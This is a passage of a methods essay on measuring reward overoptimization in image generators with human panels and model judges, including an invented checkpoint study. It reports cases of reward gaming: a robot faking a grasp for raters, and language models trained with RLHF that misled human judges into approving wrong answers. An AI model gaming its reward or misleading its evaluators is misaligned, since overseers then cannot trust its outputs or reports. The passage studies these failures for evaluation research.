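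Despite this agreement, the model judge's scores were seriously wrong in a comparison of two sets of pictures. One set came from prompts with a short, correct description of the subject, and the other from prompts with a longer plan that the generator wrote. The judge scored the first set 0.38 points higher on the scale from 0 to 2. Two people who graded pictures for 40 prompts found a difference of only 0.03, with a standard error of 0.11. An earlier test had found no sign that the judge favoured any set, but it was too small to detect a bias below about 0.45 points. Comparing two checkpoints also means comparing two sets of pictures, so a good kappa on individual pictures is not enough to trust a judge's quality curve.

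Model judges can agree with each other without agreeing closely with people. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three model judges compared pairs of pictures for how strongly they expressed certain values. The average kappa was 0.55 among the models and 0.30 among the people. But the best model's kappa with the human majority was only 0.30, and the other two models' were 0.12 to 0.14. The human majority called the pictures "about the same" in 30 of 60 pairs, while the model majority did so in only five. If such judges compared neighbouring checkpoints, they could report a clear winner where most people see no difference.

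Even the favourable result from Xu and colleagues applies only to pictures like those they tested, and nobody had trained the generator to raise this judge's score. If a judge overrates glossy pictures by one point and 5% of ordinary pictures are glossy, the error adds only 0.05 points to the average and hardly affects the kappa. If training against the judge makes 80% of the pictures glossy, the error adds 0.80 points, so the average score rises by 0.75 points without any improvement that people can see. A gold standard that also overrates glossy pictures would appear to confirm the gain.

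Researchers who want to use a model judge after such training therefore need new human ratings of pictures from late checkpoints. They should recheck the judge's agreement with individual raters and, more importantly, compare the average change in the judge's ratings between checkpoints with the change in the panel's.

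## What agreeing raters can still miss

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots without writing a formula for success. A person watched pairs of video clips and chose the one closer to the goal, a network learned to predict those choices, and the robot trained to raise the network's score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

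More raters wouldn't have helped, because they would all have seen the same illusion from the same angle. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The robot's raters could have been perfectly reliable, but their judgements lacked validity, meaning that they didn't measure what the researchers cared about. Reliability formulas can't detect this because their "true score" is only the average that infinitely many raters would give, so an error that all raters share counts as a real difference between items. Suppose quality has a variance of 0.5, a shared error adds 0.3, and each rater's own noise adds 0.8, all independent. The mean of 20 raters then has a reliability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.04) = 0.95, but its correlation with quality is √(0.5/0.84) = 0.77. With infinitely many raters, the correlation would still be only 0.79.

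### Defects that take time to see

Raters who look only briefly tend to miss the same things. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, asked visitors to a website whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. In the main phase, 37,568 people gave about 540,000 answers on 450 generated pictures and 149 photographs. After a person's first five pictures, the site chose the viewing time at random.

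| Viewing time | Correct answers on generated pictures | Generated pictures that people identified less often than chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | about 82% | 17% |

Accuracy on some pictures changed far more than the average. People correctly identified one of them 27% of the time after one second and 70% of the time after 20 seconds. If five independent viewers voted on it after one second, the majority would be wrong about 87% of the time, and increasing the panel to 21 would raise that to about 99%. With 20 seconds each, a majority of the 21 would be right about 97% of the time.

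How much extra viewing time helps also depends on the kind of defect. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy rose by 18 points for pictures with functional flaws, such as slack guitar strings or a strap that merges into a jacket, but by only 11 points for pictures with anatomical flaws or an artificial style. People seem to check hands and faces first. Visitors' comments mentioned anatomy in 61% of cases and functional flaws in only 21%, although the researchers had found functional flaws slightly more often in the pictures they examined.

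These visitors knew they were looking for fakes, and raters who only have to pick the nicer picture may well notice less. But Kamali and colleagues left out pictures that more than 90% of people got right, so the figures don't apply to glaring defects.

In a smaller test, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people set their own pace. They averaged 7.3 seconds per picture and were right 54% of the time. Slower answers were more accurate than quick ones, which were close to chance. This is weaker evidence about the effect of time, because careful people may be both slower and more accurate.

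### Image changes that sway people

Longer viewing gives less protection against changes that an optimizer has chosen for their effect. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed a faint pattern for each picture that made ten neural networks mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and chose between the two animals. They made more mistakes with this pattern than with the same pattern turned upside down, which was equally strong but had much less effect on networks. With unlimited time, the patterns generally didn't change what people saw.

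Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the brief-viewing effect raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently in the same 38 people. They also ran three experiments without a time limit, each with almost 400 people. Participants saw two versions of one picture with different faint patterns and chose the version that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. The maximum change to any pixel ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels out of 256. On average, people made the choice that the networks predicted 53% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With the weakest patterns, they did so 52% of the time in one experiment, while a neural network did so 85% of the time.

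Other researchers doubt that people and networks share much here. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found weak agreement between them, which dropped to near chance after controls for the choice of images and answers. People seemed to be guessing from superficial features such as colour. But in one experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, people saw the same pair of images with two different questions, and their choices changed with the question, which a general preference for one version can't explain.

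None of these experiments measured quality. If quality judgements were equally easy to sway, a 56% preference would correspond to 0.22 JOD. An error of that size could reverse the order of two neighbouring checkpoints but couldn't hide a collapse. The pairs were also nearly identical, so people had little else to base their choices on.

### Good pictures that make a poor set

Training can improve a generator's individual pictures but make the set it offers a user less useful. Suppose a user receives four pictures for a prompt and needs one that suits them. Each picture from the original generator suits 40% of users, independently of the others, so 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of users find at least one. After training, each picture suits 55% of users, but all four are nearly identical, so only about 55% find one. A panel that rates pictures one at a time would prefer the trained generator.

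*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the training data for both HPSv2 and PickScore as choices between two pictures for one prompt. Such choices couldn't reveal the near-identical faces in *GRPO-Guard*, so both models can miss this kind of repetition.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured this loss of variety with 3,200 prompts that asked for different people, styles, layouts and lighting. They used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev with HPS-v2.1 as the reward. The reward rose from 0.310 to 0.367, and two other scores for single pictures, ImageReward and Q-Align, also rose slightly. But style coverage fell from 0.179 to 0.044, lighting variety fell from 0.408 to 0.168, and faces became more alike.

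Raters could catch part of this loss by looking at one picture at a time. For example, anyone who reads a prompt for a black-and-white photograph can see that a colour picture is wrong. But if the prompt asks only for "a nurse" and every picture shows the same face, raters can see the problem only by looking at several pictures together.

An automatic measure can help. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calculates the average distance between all pairs of pictures, using LPIPS and the features of another network, DreamSim. For *n* pictures with distances *d*(*i*, *j*), this is

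variety = sum of *d*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

A higher diversity score isn't always better, because random defects also make pictures differ. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found language model outputs that were too varied, as well as outputs that were too similar, compared with a target set of texts. A study of images likewise needs a reference, such as the original generator's pictures for the same prompts.

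Human raters can judge whether the variety is useful. A study could show them a page of 12 pictures from each of two checkpoints and ask which page they would rather choose from. Each verdict requires 24 pictures instead of two, and thumbnails hide fine defects, so this test should supplement the ratings of single pictures.

### Immediate appeal and considered judgement

Saturated colours and heavy detail might win a quick comparison but become tiresome later. Hong and colleagues and the *Pref-GRPO* team both got oversaturated pictures when they trained generators on HPSv2. The reward model may rate such pictures more highly than people do, as Chen and colleagues believe HPS-v2.1 does with the smooth, glossy look it encourages. Or people may also favour such pictures when they choose quickly, in which case the reward model has learned their first impressions correctly.

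Only the second explanation would make a quick human panel a poor gold standard, and there is little evidence for it. The viewing-time experiments cover seconds rather than days, and participants judged what was real, not what they liked. In the *GDRO* user study, people mostly rejected the badly damaged checkpoint without any delay.

A direct test would have the same people compare the same pictures twice, a week apart, and see them several times in between. It should include pairs from early in training, in case preferences weaken generally over the week. If a late checkpoint's win rate fell from 60% to 45% while an early checkpoint's stayed near 55%, the late checkpoint's initial advantage would have come from first impressions.

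### Does training make these errors more common?

If raters' mistakes enter the training labels, the reward model learns to predict those mistakes too, and optimization favours outputs that cause them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that annotators favour conventional text even among equally correct answers. Even a perfect model of their preferences would preserve this bias.

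Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on text, where they could check the answers. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a language model's answer about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The team used 250 questions per task and compared outputs before and after reinforcement learning.

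| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong human verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preference model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. In the programming task, the judges spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The later programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for.

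Wen and colleagues also report that two people's verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63, while people's verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. A measure of what the judges had in common could have correlated with one person's verdicts at about √0.63 = 0.79. Since the correlation with correctness was lower than that, the judges' shared view of the programs was partly about something else.

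However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training had serious flaws. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, and the language model saw such a short piece of it that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The language model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so the remaining way to raise its reward was to become more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues retrained one of the three setups with full passages and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human tests.

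This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training misleads people to this extent, but the finding that the judges approved more wrong outputs after training still stands. A human panel can therefore become less valid over a training run, even if the people and the instructions stay the same. In pictures, training might similarly lead to fewer extra fingers and more slack guitar strings, but the text experiment can't show whether this happens.

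### Helping raters see more, and what it costs

Longer viewing is easy to arrange, but it can make sessions too long. If each person compares 60 pairs, going from 10 seconds per pair to 20 seconds per picture raises their time from 10 minutes to 40, which is more than ITU allows in one session. A study can save time by giving the longer test only to checkpoints near the suspected turning point. Zooming in reveals small defects, but also some that no user would see at normal size, so it's better to have raters record a verdict at normal size first.

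Raters can also mark each defect they find. This takes longer and makes them more critical, but the marks can be used to estimate roughly how many defects they missed. Suppose one person marks 30 defects and another marks 20, and 12 are the same. The second person found 40% of the first person's defects. If the second person's 20 marks are also 40% of all the defects, there are 50 in total, and the two people together have found 38. The true total is probably higher, because a defect that one person overlooks is often hard for the other to see too.

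Experts may catch more defects than other raters. In *Human vs. AI* (2024), people who reported more experience with AI-generated images tended to recognize them better, which suggests that training could help. But experts are harder to recruit, their taste may differ from users' taste, and experience with old defects may not help with new ones. Researchers can check any panel by including pictures with known defects and counting how many it catches.

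Delayed re-rating requires at least a second session, and some people won't return. If 30% drop out, a study needs to start with 29 people to finish with 20. Researchers should also check whether the people who dropped out had different preferences in the first session from those who returned.

### Is there a right answer beyond what people prefer?

One objection is that taste has no hidden correct answer. If people like glossy portraits, a researcher who calls this an error is only replacing their taste with another. More time and expertise may change people's preferences without necessarily making them more correct.

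The objection doesn't apply to the robot hand. The raters wanted a grasp, and the white lines helped them apply their own standard. The same is true of many defects in pictures. If someone praises a portrait, then notices a sixth finger and says it spoils the picture, their first verdict was wrong by their own standard.

Researchers could test how often this happens by collecting a rating, pointing out the defect and asking again. They would also need to point out something harmless, such as the colour of a chair, to a comparison group, because drawing attention to any detail suggests that it matters. Kamali and colleagues found that more time helps people recognize a generated picture, but their experiment doesn't show how often ratings would change, because someone can recognize a picture as generated and like it just as much.

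If ratings fall more for the defect than for the harmless detail, the earlier ratings overstated quality by the raters' own standards. If people see the defect and don't mind, the objection is right, and the study should accept their judgment. The same applies to bright colours that people still like a week later, and to similar faces that don't bother them on a page of 12.

Raters can agree and still miss defects that would bother people who noticed them, but that go unnoticed in ordinary use. A slack guitar string in the background may not matter to a casual viewer, but a music teacher who wants to use the picture in a lesson would have to reject it. A study that makes claims about a particular use should therefore have raters inspect the outputs the way people would in that use.

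## Finding the point where quality starts to fall

Early stopping, the simplest defence against overoptimization, ends training before the pictures collapse. Ba and colleagues object that it doesn't remove the cause, but it still leaves the developer with a usable generator if they know when to stop. A human panel can find that point if the researchers plan the whole comparison before seeing any results.

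### Planning an invented study

Suppose a team trains an image generator with reinforcement learning for 400 steps and saves it every 50 steps, which gives eight checkpoints plus the starting model. This study and its numbers are invented.

1. State the quality and the smallest drop that matters. Raters will answer one question, "Which picture would you rather use?", on a laptop at normal size. The team will count a checkpoint as worse in practice if people prefer an earlier one at least 55% of the time, a difference of 0.19 JOD.
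2. Choose the checkpoints before looking at any pictures. The team keeps all eight, including the last. Even spacing is reasonable because Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on drift, the KL divergence from the original model grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root, their measure of distance, therefore grows roughly in proportion to the steps.
3. Use fresh prompts. The team writes 900 prompts that played no part in training or in choosing the settings. Each checkpoint draws every prompt from the same random starting noise, as in the evaluations for *Pref-GRPO*, so that luck explains less of the difference between two pictures.
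4. Compare each checkpoint with the starting model and with its neighbours. That makes eight pairs with the start and seven more between neighbouring checkpoints. With one vote per prompt for each of the 15 pairs, the team needs 13,500 votes. If 150 people each make 90 comparisons at 10 seconds apiece, everyone is done in 15 minutes. All pairs appear in every session, in random order.
5. Fit one quality curve to all the votes, allowing for differences between raters and between prompts.
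6. Report an interval for the turning point, not just the checkpoint with the highest score.

### How many votes the study needs

If *n* independent votes give a preference rate of *p*, the 95% interval extends this far on either side:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 100 votes and a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a result of 55% could reflect anything from a slight dislike to a strong preference.

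To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 55% from 50%, a study needs

*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))/0.05)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a true rate of 60% would take only about 190 votes, because doubling the difference cuts the required number to roughly a quarter.

These numbers apply when raters compare two checkpoints directly. Some studies instead measure each checkpoint's win rate against a common opponent and compare the rates. Both rates contain error, so telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 votes for each checkpoint. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator for this case.

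Repeated votes on the same prompts count for less than these formulas assume. If the later checkpoint happened to draw a beautiful dog for one prompt, 20 raters would probably all prefer it, but they would have told the team about only one prompt. With *m* votes per prompt and a correlation of ρ between votes on the same prompt, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

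Suppose 20 people vote on each of 40 prompts and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 4.8, so the 800 votes give as much information as 167 independent votes, and the margin of error is 7.6 percentage points instead of 3.5.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI models that edit program code, covered 36 tasks with 13 repeats each. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes, so 13 repeats were worth between one and five independent results. The paper concludes that more tasks, but not more repeats, would have raised the study's power.

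The invented study avoids this problem within each pair by collecting one vote per prompt. But each rater votes six times on each pair, and those votes all reflect one person's taste. If they have a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1.10, and the number of votes needed rises from 780 to about 860, which is still below the planned 900.

### Fitting the curve and reading the peak

Let *q* be a checkpoint's average quality. When a particular person judges that checkpoint's picture for a particular prompt, the model for the curve is

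perceived quality = *q* + rater effect + prompt effect + random error

The rater effect is this person's particular liking or dislike for this checkpoint, such as liking the glossy look of late training. The prompt effect is how much better or worse than usual the checkpoint does on this prompt. Both effects average to zero.

The basic scaling model leaves out these two effects, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk list this omission as a limitation of their software. Teams using such software can still get reasonable intervals by resampling whole raters and whole prompts.

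The invented votes below fit a single curve exactly, whereas real votes would scatter around it.

| Version | Training step | Preferred to the start | Preferred to the previous version | Quality (JOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 50 | 60.6% | 60.6% | 0.40 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 100 | 68.2% | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 150 | 72.8% | 55.4% | 0.90 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 200 | 75.0% | 52.7% | 1.00 |
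| Checkpoint 5 | 250 | 73.9% | 48.7% | 0.95 |
| Checkpoint 6 | 300 | 69.4% | 44.6% | 0.75 |
| Checkpoint 7 | 350 | 60.6% | 40.7% | 0.40 |
| Checkpoint 8 | 400 | 47.3% | 36.8% | −0.10 |

A direct comparison of two neighbours has a margin of about 0.13 JOD. The fitted curve reduces this to about 0.10, because votes from comparisons with the start also help estimate the difference between neighbours.

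The comparisons with the start are even more useful late in the run, because errors add up along a chain of neighbouring checkpoints. If the team used all 13,500 votes to compare neighbours, the margin of error for checkpoint 8 relative to the start would be more than 0.25 JOD. With both kinds of comparison it is about 0.11, and the differences between neighbours are nearly as precise as before.

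To find an interval for the peak, the team refits the curve in every resampling round and records which checkpoint is best. By a rough calculation, checkpoint 4 would be best in about 83% of rounds, checkpoint 5 in 15% and checkpoint 3 in 2%. The best checkpoint is therefore 4 or 5.

The turning point is less certain, because quality could have peaked between two saves. If the curve has one peak and checkpoint 4 is the best saved version, the true peak lies between steps 150 and 250. If checkpoint 5 is the best, it lies between steps 200 and 300. The team should therefore report a turning point between steps 150 and 300. A smooth curve through the three highest points would peak near step 210, but the data don't justify that much precision.

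The size of the drop matters too. Checkpoint 5 is 0.05 JOD below checkpoint 4, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.15, so any decline is smaller than 0.19, the smallest drop the team cares about. At checkpoint 6, the drop is 0.25, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.37, so quality has fallen, though perhaps not by enough to matter. At checkpoint 7, the drop is 0.60, well above 0.19.

### Calculating the peak from a formula

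Researchers who have a formula for the curve can calculate its peak instead of choosing among checkpoints. Gao and colleagues give two curves as functions of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, and each peaks where its slope is zero.

For picking the best of *n* outputs, the gold score is *d*(α − β*d*) and its slope is α − 2β*d*. The peak is therefore at

*d* = α/(2β)

and its height is α²/(4β). A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is its location.

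For reinforcement learning, the gold score is *d*(α − β log *d*) and its slope is α − β − β log *d*, so the peak is at

*d* = exp(α/β − 1)

and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

Small errors in the coefficients can move these peaks a long way. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for picking the best of *n*. The peak is at *d* = 2, where *n* is about 150. If β is actually 10% lower or higher, the peak's *d* changes only to 2.2 or 1.8, but the best *n* becomes about 380 or 73.

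With reinforcement learning, the exponential magnifies the error in *d* itself. If α is 1 and β is 0.40, the peak is at *d* = 4.5. A 10% error in β puts the peak anywhere from 3.6 to 5.9. If the calculated peak corresponded to step 200, the true peak could be as early as step 160 or as late as step 264.

The errors in α and β are usually correlated because both coefficients come from the same fitted curve. If both were 10% too high, their ratio and the location of the peak would still be right. Researchers should therefore recalculate the peak's location in every resampling round instead of combining separate intervals for α and β. They also need measurements well past the peak, since β describes the decline. If the data are compatible with a β of zero, the formula sets no upper limit on the peak's location.

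A team should check that the formula suits its curve. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with exactly twice the distance under the formula for picking the best of *n*. In the invented study, quality peaks near step 210 and returns to its starting level near step 390, or 1.9 times as far. The reinforcement-learning formula would therefore fit the team's votes poorly, even though the team used reinforcement learning.

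A calculated peak also applies only to the method that produced it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than picking the best of *n* for the same change in score, and they warn against comparing the two methods by KL. They also considered retraining the reward model on fresh labels during the run. If α and β stayed the same in each of *k* rounds and the distances added up, the formula would place the peak *k* times as far out.

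### Reading the turning point by eye

In practice, researchers often find the point of failure by looking at pictures. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues place the collapse under HPSv2 at around step 160 from example pictures, and no panel rated the checkpoints. The oversaturation is severe enough that few people would dispute it, so the pictures are good evidence that the run had failed by then.

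A collapse is much weaker evidence about when quality began to fall, because it is the stage at which damage becomes obvious, and the peak may come much earlier. In the invented study, someone looking for pictures worse than the starting model's would first find them around step 390, although quality had peaked by step 300 at the latest. Gradual damage is even harder to date. When Wang and colleagues trained on UnifiedReward instead, the pictures slowly drifted towards an unnaturally dark style, and the paper doesn't give the step at which this began.

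Pinson estimated how often such informal judgements go wrong by comparing one, two or three people from one laboratory with panels of 24 people from other laboratories. One person typically ranked 10% to 13% of pairs in the opposite order to the panel, and about 30% in the worst case. With three people, the typical rate was 6% to 8%.

In the set of videos with the narrowest range of quality, the panel supported only 36% of one person's rankings, contradicted about 12%, and found no significant difference in the rest. Neighbouring checkpoints are also close in quality, so a researcher comparing their samples by eye would often see a change where a panel would find none. Comparing by eye is still a good way to decide where to add checkpoints, provided a panel then judges them.

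### Combining many model scores with a few human ones

A study that follows training with automatic scores, as Hong and colleagues did, already has thousands of cheap measurements. Researchers can use them without trusting them, by having people rate a small random sample and correcting the model's average:

corrected quality = average model score over many pictures + average of (human rating − model score) over the sample

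The model's scores and people's grades must first be on the same scale. If the model scores pictures from 0 to 100 and people grade them from 1 to 5, researchers can fit a straight line to some separate ratings and use it to convert the model's scores to grades. They should use the same line for every checkpoint. Any fixed conversion gives the right answer on average, and a poor one only makes the result less precise. People must rate a random sample of pictures, because rating only suspicious ones would make the correction too large.

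In the invented study, suppose a model judge scores 5,000 pictures from each version, and people rate another 400, one rating per picture.

| Version | Average model score | Human minus model in the sample | Corrected quality | Quality with the start's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.40 | +0.05 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 3.90 | −0.10 | 3.80 | 3.95 |
| Checkpoint 6 | 4.10 | −0.40 | 3.70 | 4.15 |
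| Checkpoint 8 | 4.30 | −0.90 | 3.40 | 4.35 |

When the team measures a new correction for each checkpoint, quality peaks at checkpoint 4. If the team measured the correction only once, on the starting model, quality would appear to rise until the end of training. The correction changes during training because training favours pictures that the judge overrates.

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) predicted how people would score a generative model from automatic judges' labels, without new human ratings. On two of its benchmarks, it was mostly right about which of two models people preferred. The method assumes that the judges' labels relate to human opinion in the same way for the new model as for the others. That is plausible for generators from different developers, but optimizing against a judge, or against a reward with similar flaws, breaks this relationship, so the result doesn't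 show that new human ratings are unnecessary for measuring overoptimization.

The best evidence for the correction comes from machine translation. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared translation systems using six datasets in which people had rated every output, so they could check each estimate against the full human result. Intervals based only on the scores of GEMBA, an AI judge, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, as intended, and were narrower than intervals from the human sample alone.

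Adding model scores reduces the number of human ratings needed to compare two systems. The reduction, as a share of the ratings, is roughly the squared correlation between the human and model score differences. A correlation of 0.5 gives a reduction of about 25%, so 400 human ratings with model scores are about as precise as 533 without them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that this kind of rule works well in simulations except with fewer than 20 human labels. The rule doesn't yet cover clustered data, so a study with several pictures per prompt should resample whole prompts.

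*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) measured the saving for comparisons between language models and found that it matched the number calculated from the correlation. The same correction therefore works for win rates. If a judge prefers the later checkpoint in 70% of all pairs, but in the sample people prefer it 25 points less often than the judge does, the corrected rate is 45%.

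Noise in the human ratings limits how much an automatic metric can save. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, reduced the cost of evaluating summaries and answers by only 7% to 13%. Their formula implies that even a perfect metric can't cut the cost by a larger share than the reliability of a single rating. That reliability was 0.11 for image quality in the ratings of AI-generated images that Re Depaolini and Hasson analysed, so the limit there would be 11%. A better question can reduce the noise. When Chaganty and colleagues had people correct a summary instead of grading it, the variance between annotators fell by about two-thirds.

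Rating the same prompts at every checkpoint often improves precision more than the model scores do. In the translation data, using different inputs for the two systems raised the variance of the corrected difference by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using paired scores to calculate the error of a difference where practical. Suppose the corrected values for checkpoints 4 and 6 each have a standard error of 0.035, and the score drops by 0.10 between them. If the checkpoints use different prompts, the margin of error for the drop is 0.097, so it is barely significant. If they use the same prompts and their corrections correlate at 0.5, the margin shrinks to 0.069 and the drop is clearly significant.

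### Mistakes that create or hide a decline

One common mistake is to choose the best checkpoint and report its quality from the same votes. Suppose all eight checkpoints are exactly as good as the starting model, and each is compared with it in 100 votes. The highest-scoring checkpoint will win about 57% of its votes on average, so the team would report an improvement that doesn't exist. Later checkpoints would then seem to have declined from this false peak. The team can avoid this by using half of the prompts to choose the checkpoint and the other half to measure it, or by collecting new votes on new prompts.

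Stopping when the result looks good causes a similar error. If two checkpoints are equally good and a team runs a test after every 100 votes, up to 1,000, it will find a "significant" difference at some point in about 19% of studies instead of 5%. The team should fix the number of votes in advance or use a stricter threshold at each look, about 1% for ten looks. Chaganty and colleagues suggest stopping once the interval reaches a chosen width. For preference rates near 50%, the width hardly depends on which checkpoint is ahead, so this rule favours neither.

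Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 34%. *evalci* corrects for every comparison made, including any that a team doesn't report. One of its methods, Holm's, requires the smallest of eight *p*-values to be below 0.05/8, or about 0.006, the next below 0.05/7, and so on.

The opposite mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "no decline". If people prefer a later checkpoint only 45% of the time, a test with 100 votes has about a 17% chance of detecting the decline. Small panels that grade single items have the same problem. Pinson found that a nine-person test reliably detects only differences of at least 1.0 to 1.4 grades on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.5 grades for the best-run tests with 24 people. Small declines can also add up. If each of three successive checkpoints gets 48% of the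 votes against the one before it, no single result may be significant, but the total loss is 0.22 JOD, more than the invented team was willing to accept.

A team can claim that quality held up only if the interval contains no drop large enough to matter, as was the case for checkpoint 5. It should also state the smallest drop its design could detect. In the invented study, this is about 0.14 JOD between neighbouring checkpoints, or a 54% preference, with 80% power. The code-editing study also reports its smallest detectable effects, because power calculated from the observed result adds no information beyond the *p*-value.

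### What to disclose

A published turning point should come with:

- the exact question, the viewing conditions and the smallest drop that matters, with a statement of when the team fixed them
- the reward, the training method, the steps of all saved checkpoints and the reason for leaving any out
- the source and number of prompts, the pictures per prompt, the number of raters and the votes per person
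- the votes for every pair, including ties, and the rule for excluding raters
- the formula for the curve, how it handles raters and prompts, and how well it fits
- the interval for the turning point and the smallest drop the study could detect
- for any model scores, the conversion to the human scale and the correction at each checkpoint, with the size of the human sample
- the rule for ending data collection, the number of interim looks and the number of comparisons tested
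- which votes the team used to choose the best checkpoint and which to measure it
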